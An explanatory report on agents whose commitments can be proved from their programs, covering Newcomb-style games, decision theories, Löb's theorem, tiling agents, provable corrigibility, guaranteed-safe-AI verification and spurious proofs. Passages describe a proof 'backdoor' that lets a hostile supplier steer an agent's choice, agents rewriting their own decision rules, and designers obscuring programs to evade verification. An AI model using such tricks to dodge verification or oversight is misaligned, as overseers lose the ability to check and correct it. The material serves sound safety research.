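# Agents whose commitments can be proved from their programs

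## The commitment problem and games with a predictor

A verifiable agent is one whose action an outside party can prove from its program. Logicians, game theorists and decision theorists study such agents as a possible answer to the commitment problem. An agent often gains if others expect it to act in a certain way, but once they have relied on that expectation, it does better by acting otherwise. Others who foresee this don't believe it will act as they would need it to, and the agent loses the benefit. If they could prove from its program what it will do, they would not have to trust what it says.

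The best-known example from the philosophy of rational choice is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver a great reward for a lift home, but he cannot pay until he gets there. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away, and he knows that he never does what will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he would not pay. The driver knows it too, and the man spends the night in the desert.

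Later authors raised the stakes and called the case Parfit's hitchhiker. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the hitchhiker is dying, and the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town. She detects lies with 99% accuracy, and death is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. If her accuracy is the same for honest and dishonest hitchhikers, one who would pay in town has an expected loss of $10,990, because he pays $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and dies in the other. One who would not pay has an expected loss of $990,000.

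Parfit rejected the reply that the hitchhiker could simply decide to pay. A man who knows that he never does what is worse for him knows that he will not pay, and he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. A resolution made in the desert therefore helps only if it changes how he will choose in town. The story also works without giving the driver strange motives. In Yudkowsky's 2016 wiki article *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, she asks for an honest answer because she would rather not chase the money through a small claims court.

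### Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The physicist William Newcomb devised a purer form of the problem, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A player faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the player chooses, a predictor with an excellent record forecasts the choice, puts the million in B if and only if the forecast is one-boxing, and leaves. A predictor game is any game in which another party acts on a forecast of the agent's choice.

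The predictor does not have to be very good. Let c be the chance that the forecast is correct, the same for both kinds of player. Then

- a one-boxer expects c × $1,000,000;
- a two-boxer expects (1 − c) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The one-boxer expects more when 2,000,000c is greater than 1,001,000, which means the predictor's accuracy c must exceed 0.5005. At 90% accuracy, the one-boxer expects $900,000 and the two-boxer $101,000. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the small prize divided by the large one. Both sides of the debate accept that, with these prizes, one-boxers end up richer on average than two-boxers even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to take one box.

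In the transparent version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the player can see into both boxes. The predictor fills B if and only if she forecasts that the player, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this game has the same structure as the hitchhiker's situation, with the full box corresponding to the rescue and leaving the $1,000 corresponding to paying the driver. Yet many people feel that one should pay the driver but take both boxes. For verification, it matters that the predictor needs to know what the player would do in a situation that may never arise, since a player whom she expects to take both boxes never sees them both full.

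Two agents can stand in this relation to each other. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Authors use different payoffs for the game. From here on, this report uses the following ones, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
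| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, and 3 more if the other player cooperates, whatever he does himself. Each player therefore has a reason to defect, but if both defect, each gets 0 instead of the 2 he would get if both cooperated.

Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other declines his thousand. The other prisoner fills the predictor's role even though he forecasts nothing, because Lewis held that a prediction need not come before the choice or be anyone's belief. The problem requires only some process, outside the player's causal control, whose outcome is evidence of what he will do. The clearest example is a simulation, in which someone puts a replica of the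 player in a replica of his situation and watches what it does. The other prisoner is also a replica of the player, though a less accurate one.

Lewis's rule also applies to the payoffs in the table. The small prize is 1 and the large one is 3, so r is one third and the threshold is two thirds. A direct calculation gives the same result: if the other player makes the same choice with probability c, cooperating yields 2c − (1 − c) on average and defecting yields 3(1 − c), so cooperating yields more when c is above 2/3. That threshold is much higher than 50.05%, and two strangers may well fall short of it.

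An old argument holds that perfectly rational players in the same position must reach the same answer, so each should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. It depends heavily on the players being alike and knowing it. Barasz and colleagues instead assume that each player is a program and can read the other's source code.

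### What three decision theories recommend

Philosophers disagree about what a rational agent does in these games, and the disagreement is easiest to see in a formula. All three of the theories below tell an agent with observations x to choose the action a with the greatest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the value of an outcome, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does a. They differ over the supposition. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability: how likely is o, given the news that the agent does a? Causal decision theory (CDT) supposes that the act changes and lets only its physical effects change with it. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, treats the decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and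 supposes that this output changes everywhere at once, including inside any predictor who has modelled the agent.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Transparent version, both boxes full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Hitchhiker, safely in town | refuses | refuses | pays |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact twin | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
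| Smoking lesion | smokes | refrains | smokes |

(In the smoking lesion problem a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless.)

The case for CDT is that the boxes are already full or empty. Lewis took both, and in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) he answered the taunts of one-boxers with their millions by saying that he would have been a thousand dollars poorer had he taken only one box. Causal theorists add that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. Parfit's book gives an example in favour of keeping the two questions apart. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him visibly insane, so that threats no longer move him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. EDT takes one box in the standard Newcomb problem and gets rich, but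 it also tells people to give up smoking to avoid bad news about a lesion they cannot affect, and it refuses to pay the driver, because paying brings no further good news to someone already in town. (Some refined versions of EDT do smoke, but they also take both boxes.) FDT's proponents reckon that it does well in every row, and they reply to the charge of rewarded irrationality that the predictor responds only to the predicted action, however the agent arrives at it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede a difficulty, which is that FDT asks what would follow if a fixed function had an output that it does not have. That is like asking what would follow if a correct sum had come out differently, and they had no satisfactory account of such reasoning.

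The proposal to build verifiable agents does not depend on settling which decision theory is right. Even a causal decision theorist would accept a device that forces her to take one box if she were offered it before the predictor makes the forecast, because the device would then cause the million to appear. Parfit similarly said that self-interest gives people reason to make themselves trustworthy if they can. All sides can agree that an agent benefits from being a one-boxer, provided that it becomes one early enough and the predictor can tell.

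### Ways to be believed

People mostly solve the problem by changing the payoffs. In the table above, a contract that fines a defector more than 1 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, and an enforceable debt of $1,000 would have saved the hitchhiker. Such agreements need a court or some other enforcer that is cheap relative to the sum at stake.

Reputation can support cooperation without a court, but only if the players might meet again. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes how cooperation can become stable if a game repeats or if players link it to other games. One self-sustaining norm is tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move). Against a tit-for-tat player in the game above, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round. Defecting is therefore not worthwhile when the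 chance of another round is above one in three. Reputation doesn't help strangers in a desert who will not meet again, or players in a game where a single betrayal is decisive, because they have no next round.

The remaining option is to let the other party inspect the decision procedure itself. The drug in Parfit's robbery works this way, because it would have achieved nothing if the robber had not been able to see its effects. People can offer only glimpses of how they decide, and Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI Safety* that they make up for it with contracts, treaties and audits. Some agents are easier to inspect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that a company can read another company's bylaws, and one software system can read another's source code. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the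 other program's source code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

Inspection has a clear advantage in one-shot games because it needs neither an enforcer nor a second round. The reader of a program must still infer what it will do from its text. Running the program is an obvious method, but the run never finishes if the program starts by running the reader. The alternative is to reason about the text, which amounts to verification only if someone specifies exactly what counts as valid reasoning.

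### Proof systems and Löb's theorem

A program is a finite set of instructions that turns an input into an output, and its source code is the text of those instructions. In a program game, the input is the opponent's source code and the output is "cooperate" or "defect". A proof system is a fixed set of axioms and rules. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. A computer can therefore check any proposed proof, and can search for proofs by going through all texts in order of length. The usual proof system is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication, and include the principle of induction.

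A theory of whole numbers can deal with programs and proofs because both are texts, and texts can be encoded as numbers. *Provability Logic* (Church, 2022) presents Kurt Gödel's method, which gives each symbol a number and turns a string of symbols into a product of prime powers. Factoring the product recovers the string. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation with numbers, which PA can express. For any sentence p, the sentence □p means that some number encodes a PA proof of p.

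"PA proves p" is a claim about PA made from outside it, while the similar-sounding □p is a sentence of arithmetic that can be used as a line in a PA proof. Whenever PA proves p, it also proves □p, because it can verify the calculation that checks the proof.

PA is sound if everything it proves is true. Mathematicians generally assume that it is, and anyone who relies on proofs about an agent must assume the same, because a proof in an unsound system that the agent cooperates doesn't guarantee that it will. However, some true sentences are not provable in PA. Gödel constructed a sentence G for which PA proves "G if and only if not □G". If PA proved G, it would also prove both □G and "not □G", which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to there being no such proof.

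If a program halts on a given input, PA can always prove what it outputs, because the proof can follow the computation step by step. But a statement that something will never happen, such as that a search will never succeed, can be true without being provable in PA. An agent that searches for proofs gives rise to many such statements.

Martin Löb proved the result that governs these cases in 1955. **Löb's theorem: if PA proves "□p implies p", then PA proves p.** The same holds of any system that extends PA in the ordinary way. The proof uses three facts about □, and Church sets them out as follows:

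- (a) If PA proves p, then PA proves □p.
- (b) PA proves that if □(p → q) and □p, then □q.
- (c) PA proves □p → □□p.

It also uses the diagonal lemma, which generalizes Gödel's construction. For any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has the property. Suppose that PA proves □p → p. Then PA proves each of the following lines.

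1. B ↔ (□B → p), for a suitable sentence B. The diagonal lemma supplies B.
2. □(B → (□B → p)), from line 1 by (a).
3. □B → (□□B → □p), from line 2 by using (b) twice.
4. □B → □p, from line 3, because (c) gives □B → □□B.
5. □B → p, from line 4 and the supposition that □p → p.
6. B, because line 5 is the right-hand side of line 1.
7. □B, from line 6 by (a).
8. p, from lines 5 and 7.

The supposition enters only at line 5. Everything before it holds for any p at all.

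The theorem is surprising because "□p implies p" means only that if PA proves p, then p is true, yet PA can prove this only for those p that it already proves. When p is "0 = 1", the implication amounts to the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proved it, then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

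If PA is consistent, an agent that cooperates unless PA proves 0 = 1 always cooperates, but PA cannot prove that it does. This agent is an idealisation, since no actual program could finish the search for such a proof. The same limit affects much simpler opponents. Barasz and colleagues note that PA proves that an unconditional defector defects, but does not prove that there is no PA proof that it cooperates. Proving this second fact requires PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent.

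Löb's theorem also has a constructive use. If a program is written so that a proof of some outcome p would bring p about, PA can establish "□p implies p" from the source code alone, without assuming that whatever it proves is true. By the theorem, PA then proves p outright. An agent that reasons about its own output as part of the world can easily end up in this position, which is why Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to the theorem, announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015). The standard example is FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. Predictors that search for proofs about an agent raise the same kind of self-reference.

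## What "provably friendly" would have to mean

The idea of a provably friendly machine came from a different worry than the hitchhiker's. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, define Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while it improves itself. They had in mind a machine that rewrites its own code many times, and whose good initial goals would be worth little if a later rewrite damaged them.

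Yudkowsky (2008) made the case for proof in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. An AI with access to its own source code could in principle change its goals, but he saw no reason why it would want to. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. The AI could still change its goals by mistake. Chip designers also have to guard against mistakes, since nobody can patch 155 million transistors after a chip leaves the factory, and they use proofs that humans guide and machines check. A machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might combine the human designer's inventiveness with the checker's reliability, and prove each change to its own code correct before making it. He offered this only as one way its goals might remain knowably stable.

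Such a proof compares the agent before and after a rewrite. It assumes the original goals were good, and it does not establish what the agent will do when a driver asks for $1,000.

### Values, policy and action

"Friendly" can describe an agent's values, the policy it follows, or what it does on a particular occasion. A proof could be about any of these.

| Object of proof | What the proof establishes | Example |
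|---|---|---|
| Values | Which outcomes the agent ranks above others | It prefers more human welfare to less |
| Policy | What it does in every situation it can meet | It always takes the action that causes the most welfare |
| Action | What it does in one named game | Once in town, it pays the driver $1,000 |

A proof of an agent's policy lets others work out what it will do in a given game. A proof of its values isn't enough to establish its policy or its action, because the policy also depends on the agent's beliefs and its decision rule, such as CDT or FDT. In Levine's example, a drone whose only goal is to deliver a pizza will set it down in traffic if its map marks a highway as the customer's address. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, treats decision theory,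 the specification of values, and "Vingean reflection" (reasoning about agents smarter than oneself) as separate problems.

### A friendly agent in the desert

Suppose that the stranded hitchhiker is a machine, and that its designers have proved that it always takes the action whose causal consequences are best for human welfare. It promises the driver $1,000. Once it reaches town the ride is over, and the only thing left for such an agent to consider is what the money will do. Say that $1,000 does 1,000 units of good in the driver's hands and 3,000 units in the hands of a famine-relief charity. The agent gives it to the charity. (If word would get round and make people less willing to deal with the machine, it would count that cost too, and it would pay if the cost came to more than 2,000 units. Assume that nobody else will hear of it.)

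The driver can work out before she opens the car door that the agent's promise to pay her is worthless. The proof that the agent is friendly shows that it always does what is causally best, and she knows that the charity would make better use of the money, so the agent will not pay her.

This is bad for human welfare by the agent's own measure. Suppose the machine's survival is worth 1,000,000 units of good to other people and the driver, as before, judges correctly 99% of the time. In the best outcome, the machine gets its ride and the charity gets the money. Compared with that, a machine that would pay loses 2,000 units in 99 cases out of 100 and 1,000,000 in the other, an average loss of 11,980. The causal welfare-maximiser loses 990,000 on average. If the driver reads a proof and so never errs, the losses are 2,000 and 1,000,000 respectively.

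If the machine keeps the same values but uses FDT as its decision rule, it pays, as an FDT agent does in the original story. So two agents with the same concern for human welfare do opposite things in the same game. Nor does the driver need a friendly passenger, because a machine that cares only about collecting stamps will still pay her if its program contains a payment routine it cannot skip.

A defender of the causal agent could reply that it would bind itself early, as a causal decision theorist would before Newcomb's predictor makes the forecast. If it has the ability and the time, it will rewrite itself in the desert into an agent that pays. That seems right, but the theorem about causal welfare-maximising is then no longer true of the agent that arrives in town. If the designers had also proved that the machine never changes its decision rule, they would have proved that it stays in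 the desert. Yudkowsky's requirement that each rewrite keep the agent's goals allows the rewrite in the desert, since the machine still values welfare and has changed only how it chooses.

The designers have two ways to make the machine credible. They can build in a decision rule under which it pays, either FDT or a plain rule that it keeps its promises. Or they can prove only that if the machine has agreed to pay and reaches town, it transfers $1,000. Either way, "it always takes the causally best action" and "it pays even when the charity would do more good" cannot both be true of one program, so a sound proof system will not prove both. The designers have to add an exception to the claim of friendliness and decide how wide to make it. A rule to keep every promise would also hold the machine to promises it should never have made.

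The choice between these proofs depends on who will read them. The public or a regulator wants to know whether to allow the machine at all, and a proof about one payment is nearly useless for that. The driver wants to know only about one payment, so she doesn't need to examine the designers' definition of human welfare, which she may not share. She still has to accept that the proof system is sound, understand the statement it proves, and have reason to believe that the proof is about the machine in front of her.

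*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) derives one kind of good behaviour from an agent's values. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi considers an assistant that can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. Its utility is a weighted sum of five terms, with deference to the human weighted most and usefulness at the task least. Waiting scores 1 on deference and acting scores −1, so waiting gains twice the deference weight over acting. If that gain exceeds the most that truthfulness, caution and usefulness could together contribute in favour of acting, every optimal assistant waits. The derivation works because Nayebi fixes the game and the possible moves as well as the values, and assumes that the assistant chooses optimally.

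Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. Some policies satisfy the conditions for corrigibility but do harm on average, and others do good while violating them. To show that the assistant's deference produces a net benefit, he has to assume that the human switches the assistant off whenever the evidence favours doing so, and that an immediate shutdown is not itself harmful on average. A policy proved corrigible may therefore still fall short of friendliness because of the people around the agent.

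### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky's original proposal has a different problem when the agent tries to prove that a rewritten version of itself will behave well. Suppose an agent with a goal G performs an action b only if its proof system T proves b → G, "if b is done, G is achieved". It is deciding whether to build a successor with the same goal, rule and proof system, but more computing power. It can reason as follows.

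1. The successor will do b only if it finds a proof in T of b → G. The agent can establish this from the successor's program.
2. So for whatever action b the successor takes, □(b → G).
3. Therefore b → G, and the successor's action achieves the goal.

The move from line 2 to line 3 relies on the principle that if T proves b → G, then b → G is true. The agent needs this principle for every action the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, T proves an instance of it only if T already proves b → G. The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that each of the successor's possible actions works. But the point of building a better successor is that it will find actions the agent has not thought of.

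Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. An agent can get past it by giving its successor a weaker proof system. If the agent's system is T plus axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, it can make the move to line 3 for a successor that uses plain T. That successor must in turn give its own successor a still weaker system, so an agent that starts with ten layers of such axioms can have only ten generations of successors.

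A tiling agent is one that approves successors built like itself, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that there are ways to avoid the loss of strength. One is to put an unspecified whole number κ into the proof system, which every generation shares. An agent may conclude from a proof of a statement about κ only that the statement holds for κ − 1. Agents act on proofs that the goal will be safe for κ more steps, whatever κ may be. A successor's proof then counts for κ − 1 steps, which is enough because building the successor used up one step. Another way is to use an endless descending sequence of proof systems, each of which can prove the next one reliable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that such methods only partly resolved the puzzle, and they described their extension to agents that reason with probabilities as very crude.

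The driver avoids the obstacle completely because she only needs to know the output of one program that halts on one input, which PA can always prove. The difficulty arises with claims about everything an agent and its descendants will ever do, and Yudkowsky's kind of friendliness is such a claim. Nayebi finds a similar limit by a different argument. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker has modified will ever violate corrigibility, but checks over a fixed number of steps are feasible.

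### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which concerns proof, does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on his remark. It defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. An agent's properties tile if its earlier selves trust its later ones in this sense. The causal hitchhiker fails this test because, in the desert, it would prefer to modify its later self at the cash machine.

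Demski and colleagues therefore work with updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in. Their example is counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that pays can expect to gain $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses money, so CDT and EDT agents refuse, but a UDT agent pays. It pays the driver for the same reason, so it needs no rewrite in the desert.

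The proofs that UDT agents have no motive to rewrite themselves rest on assumptions of differing strength. In one version of UDT, the agent chooses its entire policy in a single calculation. If outcomes depend only on outward behaviour, any plan that includes a rewrite has a counterpart that behaves identically without one, so the rewrite gains nothing. This proof takes only a few lines, but it has little bearing on whether an agent can trust its later selves, because no later self makes a decision of its own.

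The more realistic version decides case by case, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a button twice, with its memory of the first press erased, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red. The theorem for this version has to exclude such cases by assumption. It also lets each rewrite change only the response to one observation, and it requires the agent to judge the value of its future choices about as well as if it knew what they would be. Demski and colleagues compare this last requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call their results sketches, and they have no satisfactory theorem for agents that, like all real ones, cannot work out all the consequences of their beliefs.

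Even if someone closed these gaps, the result would show only that an agent's values are stable, and a tiling agent with bad values would keep them just as reliably. The result also depends on the assumption about outward behaviour. A driver who cares only whether she gets paid satisfies this assumption. If she instead turned away every program written in an unfamiliar style, she would violate it, and her passengers would have a reason to rewrite themselves.

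### Guaranteed safe AI

More recent work tries to prove that a system's effects stay within stated limits, without first proving what the system values. David Dalrymple and colleagues named the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a similar £59m programme, which Dalrymple directed until Nora Ammann took over.

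In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that a specification can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing. The evidence may be a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check. For a power grid controller, it could be a function that assigns a number to each state of the grid, along with a check that the number never rises under the controller. A grid that starts below the danger level then stays below it. An AI system can search for the certificate, and nobody has to trust that system, because a small checker confirms the result.

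The usual objection is that the proof covers only a model of the world. Designers might prove that the hitchhiking machine pays in a model where the cash machine always works. If the cash machine is empty that night, the theorem is still correct, but the driver doesn't get paid. The specification can also be wrong. Levine imagines a tool for proving inequalities that returns a valid formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended.

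Ammann accepts that such guarantees are relative to a formal model, and the programme tries to reduce the risk that the model is wrong. The model can include uncertainty, even when nobody can assign it a single probability. A monitor can compare sensor readings with what the model allows, and the proof can cover a backup controller. People can then concentrate on auditing the model and the specification while machines check the rest. These measures help, but a monitor is useful only if the mismatch shows up in the data before the harm is done. It can't detect a danger that the model omits and no sensor measures, and an agent dealing with people will meet many of those.

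The reply works best for software, because a program is a text and the model used in the proof can stay close to it. Ammann points to HACMS, an American military research programme, in which verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel held up under sustained attack by testers, including on a manned helicopter. The main limit has been the effort such proofs take, which AI is reducing. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs), describes how Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for the smart-contract language Move in 39,000 lines. Anthropic's Claude models repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed a person. In the same piece, an engineer on Microsoft's SymCrypt cryptography library says that his team verifies code faster than it can write it. Ammann's thesis,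 by contrast, starts from the complaint that verification has fallen far behind the code that AI produces. Both can be true, since SymCrypt is one library with expert staff.

The programme has meanwhile become less ambitious about governing AI itself. In its original thesis, from early 2024, it hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach users only through verifiable "gatekeepers". Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on that is unlikely, and the programme aims instead to make society more resilient. It had also planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled this phase because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the same skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18m to the mathematical tools and dropped a planned second round of projects on physical infrastructure.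 According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, eight cybersecurity projects now share £22m to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. They include work on containing AI agents and on the code on Android phones. A proof that a payment routine pays would fit among these projects, but to prove that an agent cares about human welfare, researchers would first have to define welfare in a form the verifier could read.

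## A predictor that reads the agent's program

Like the driver who finds the stranded hitchhiker, the predictor in Newcomb's problem needs a proof about one action. Writing the game as a program shows how much the agent gains from such a proof. The version below rearranges one from *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010). The agent returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, and the whole program returns the agent's winnings.

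```
def world():
    box_b = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0    # the forecast
    if agent() == 1:                          # the choice
        return box_b
    return box_b + 1000
```

The program calls the agent twice, first to forecast its choice and then to get the choice itself. The agent is deterministic, so both calls return the same value and the predictor is never wrong. But if the agent begins by running the predictor, the two call each other forever and the predictor never produces a forecast. To avoid this, a search for a proof of what the agent will choose can replace the first call. The designer must then decide what the predictor does when the search finds no proof.

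### Two predictors and four agents

A strict predictor fills box B only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. A lenient predictor fills box B unless it finds a proof that the agent two-boxes. (In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, have the same two defaults.)

PA can prove what any halting program outputs, so a predictor with unlimited time could classify every agent that halts. A real predictor can search for proofs only up to some limit, so it may fail to classify an agent whose choice depends on a calculation too long for it to follow. There are also idealised agents that no PA search can classify, such as one that one-boxes unless PA proves 0 = 1. If the proof system is sound, the winnings are as follows.

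| Agent | Strict predictor | Lenient predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Provable one-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Unprovable one-boxer | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Provable two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Unprovable two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Whether an agent benefits from being provable depends on what the predictor does when its search fails. A one-boxer gains a million dollars by being provable if the predictor is strict, but gains nothing by it if the predictor is lenient. With the lenient predictor, a two-boxer gains a million dollars by being unprovable.

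An agent may not know which predictor it will meet. If the predictor is strict with probability q, an unprovable two-boxer expects $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000, while a provable one-boxer gets $1,000,000 from either predictor. The provable one-boxer does better when q exceeds one in a thousand. That threshold is the small prize divided by the large one, so if the prizes were closer in size, the agent would need to be much surer that it faced a strict predictor.

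The strict predictor's only mistake is to leave the box empty for one-boxers it can't read, and the lenient predictor's only mistake is to fill it for two-boxers it can't read. A driver who would lose money on a passenger who doesn't pay has a reason to be strict, although she will leave behind some hitchhikers who would have paid. If she is lenient, more of her passengers will probably fail to pay over time, because designers who don't want their machines to pay can make the programs hard to read.

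### An agent that chooses by proof

Each agent in the table always does the same thing. A more general agent would read the world program to work out what to do. One simple method is to replace every call to agent() with 1 and run the program, do the same with 2, and return whichever number gave the higher result. This works for the program above. It fails if the predictor contains a copy of the agent that is written differently, because running that copy doesn't call agent(). It also fails against the strict and lenient predictors, which analyze the agent's text.

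Slepnev's agent looks for proofs instead. It goes through all proofs up to a fixed length, collects theorems of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u", and returns the a with the largest u. If another program inside the world provably returns the same value as the agent, the search can discover this and take it into account. In the original Newcomb program, two theorems follow from the text of world() alone:

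- if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000;
- if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000.

So the agent one-boxes, which makes the condition in the second theorem false. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever its conclusion, so "if agent() = 2, then world() = 50,000,000" is also true.

Slepnev explains why a theorem like that could not mislead the agent. If the search had found it, the agent would have returned 2. The first half would then be true, so world() would have to return 50,000,000, but its code makes it return 1,000, so PA would have proved something false. As long as PA is sound, then, the agent can't choose an action because of a theorem that overstates its payoff. This argument is valid, but the agent can't complete it itself, because PA does not prove its own soundness.

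It doesn't protect against a theorem that understates an action's payoff, because the agent then doesn't take the action and the theorem is never tested.

### Spurious proofs

Demski's wiki entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* (2022) describes such theorems as low valuations of an action that can be proved only because they are self-fulfilling. The usual example is a choice between $5 and $10, with nothing else at stake. Benson-Tilsen (2014) derives the failure line by line in *UDT with Known Search Order*. Suppose the agent tests possible values for the $10 in a fixed order, starting with 0, and records the first one it can prove. Let p be the sentence "the agent takes the $5".

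1. PA proves from the world's code that if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5. The agent finds this proof.
2. Suppose □p. The agent can take only one of the two sums, so □(the agent does not take the $10).
3. A false first half makes any "if" sentence true, so □(if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0).
4. The agent tests 0 first, so it finds the proof in line 3, records 0 for the $10 and takes the $5. So p is true.
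5. PA can carry out lines 2 to 4 itself, so PA proves □p → p.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p.

The agent takes the $5 without making a logical mistake. The sentence "If the agent takes the $10, it gets 0" is true because the agent doesn't take the $10.

Line 4 holds only if PA can prove the order in which the agent searches. Line 4 can't hold for every order, because then the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. So the danger depends on how the designer wrote the search.

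Whoever supplies an agent's proofs can also cause it to choose badly. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012), an agent checks a proof from another program and acts on it if it is valid. The other program searches for a proof of the statement X: "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5". If X is provable, the program finds the proof, the agent takes the $5, and X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable, so the agent receives a valid proof that it should take the smaller sum. *Pitfalls with Proofs*, an introduction to the subject, calls this a backdoor, since anyone who can show the agent such proofs can make it do anything.

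An agent could also find a spurious proof by accident, without a hostile proof supplier. Slepnev points out that if the $10 comes only after a long calculation, the genuine proof that $10 is better has to follow that calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it. A searcher that looks first at actions with short proofs could then find the spurious one first.

### Acting against any proof of one's own action

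Vladimir Nesov proposed the standard remedy, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) formalizes it. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that instantly determines whether a given program ever stops. It can therefore determine whether a statement has a proof, because a program that searches for the proof stops only if there is one.

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action a, take a.
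2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a value u such that PA proves "if the agent takes a, it gets u".
3. Take the action with the highest value.

People call the first rule "playing chicken with the universe". In Newcomb's problem, suppose PA proved that one-boxing yields $42. PA also proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't one-box, so PA would prove that it doesn't. By rule 1 the agent would then one-box, and PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, this never happens, so PA proves only the correct value for each action, the agent one-boxes, and rule 1 never applies. The spurious argument about the $10 fails for the same reason, since line 2 now leads the agent to take the $10.

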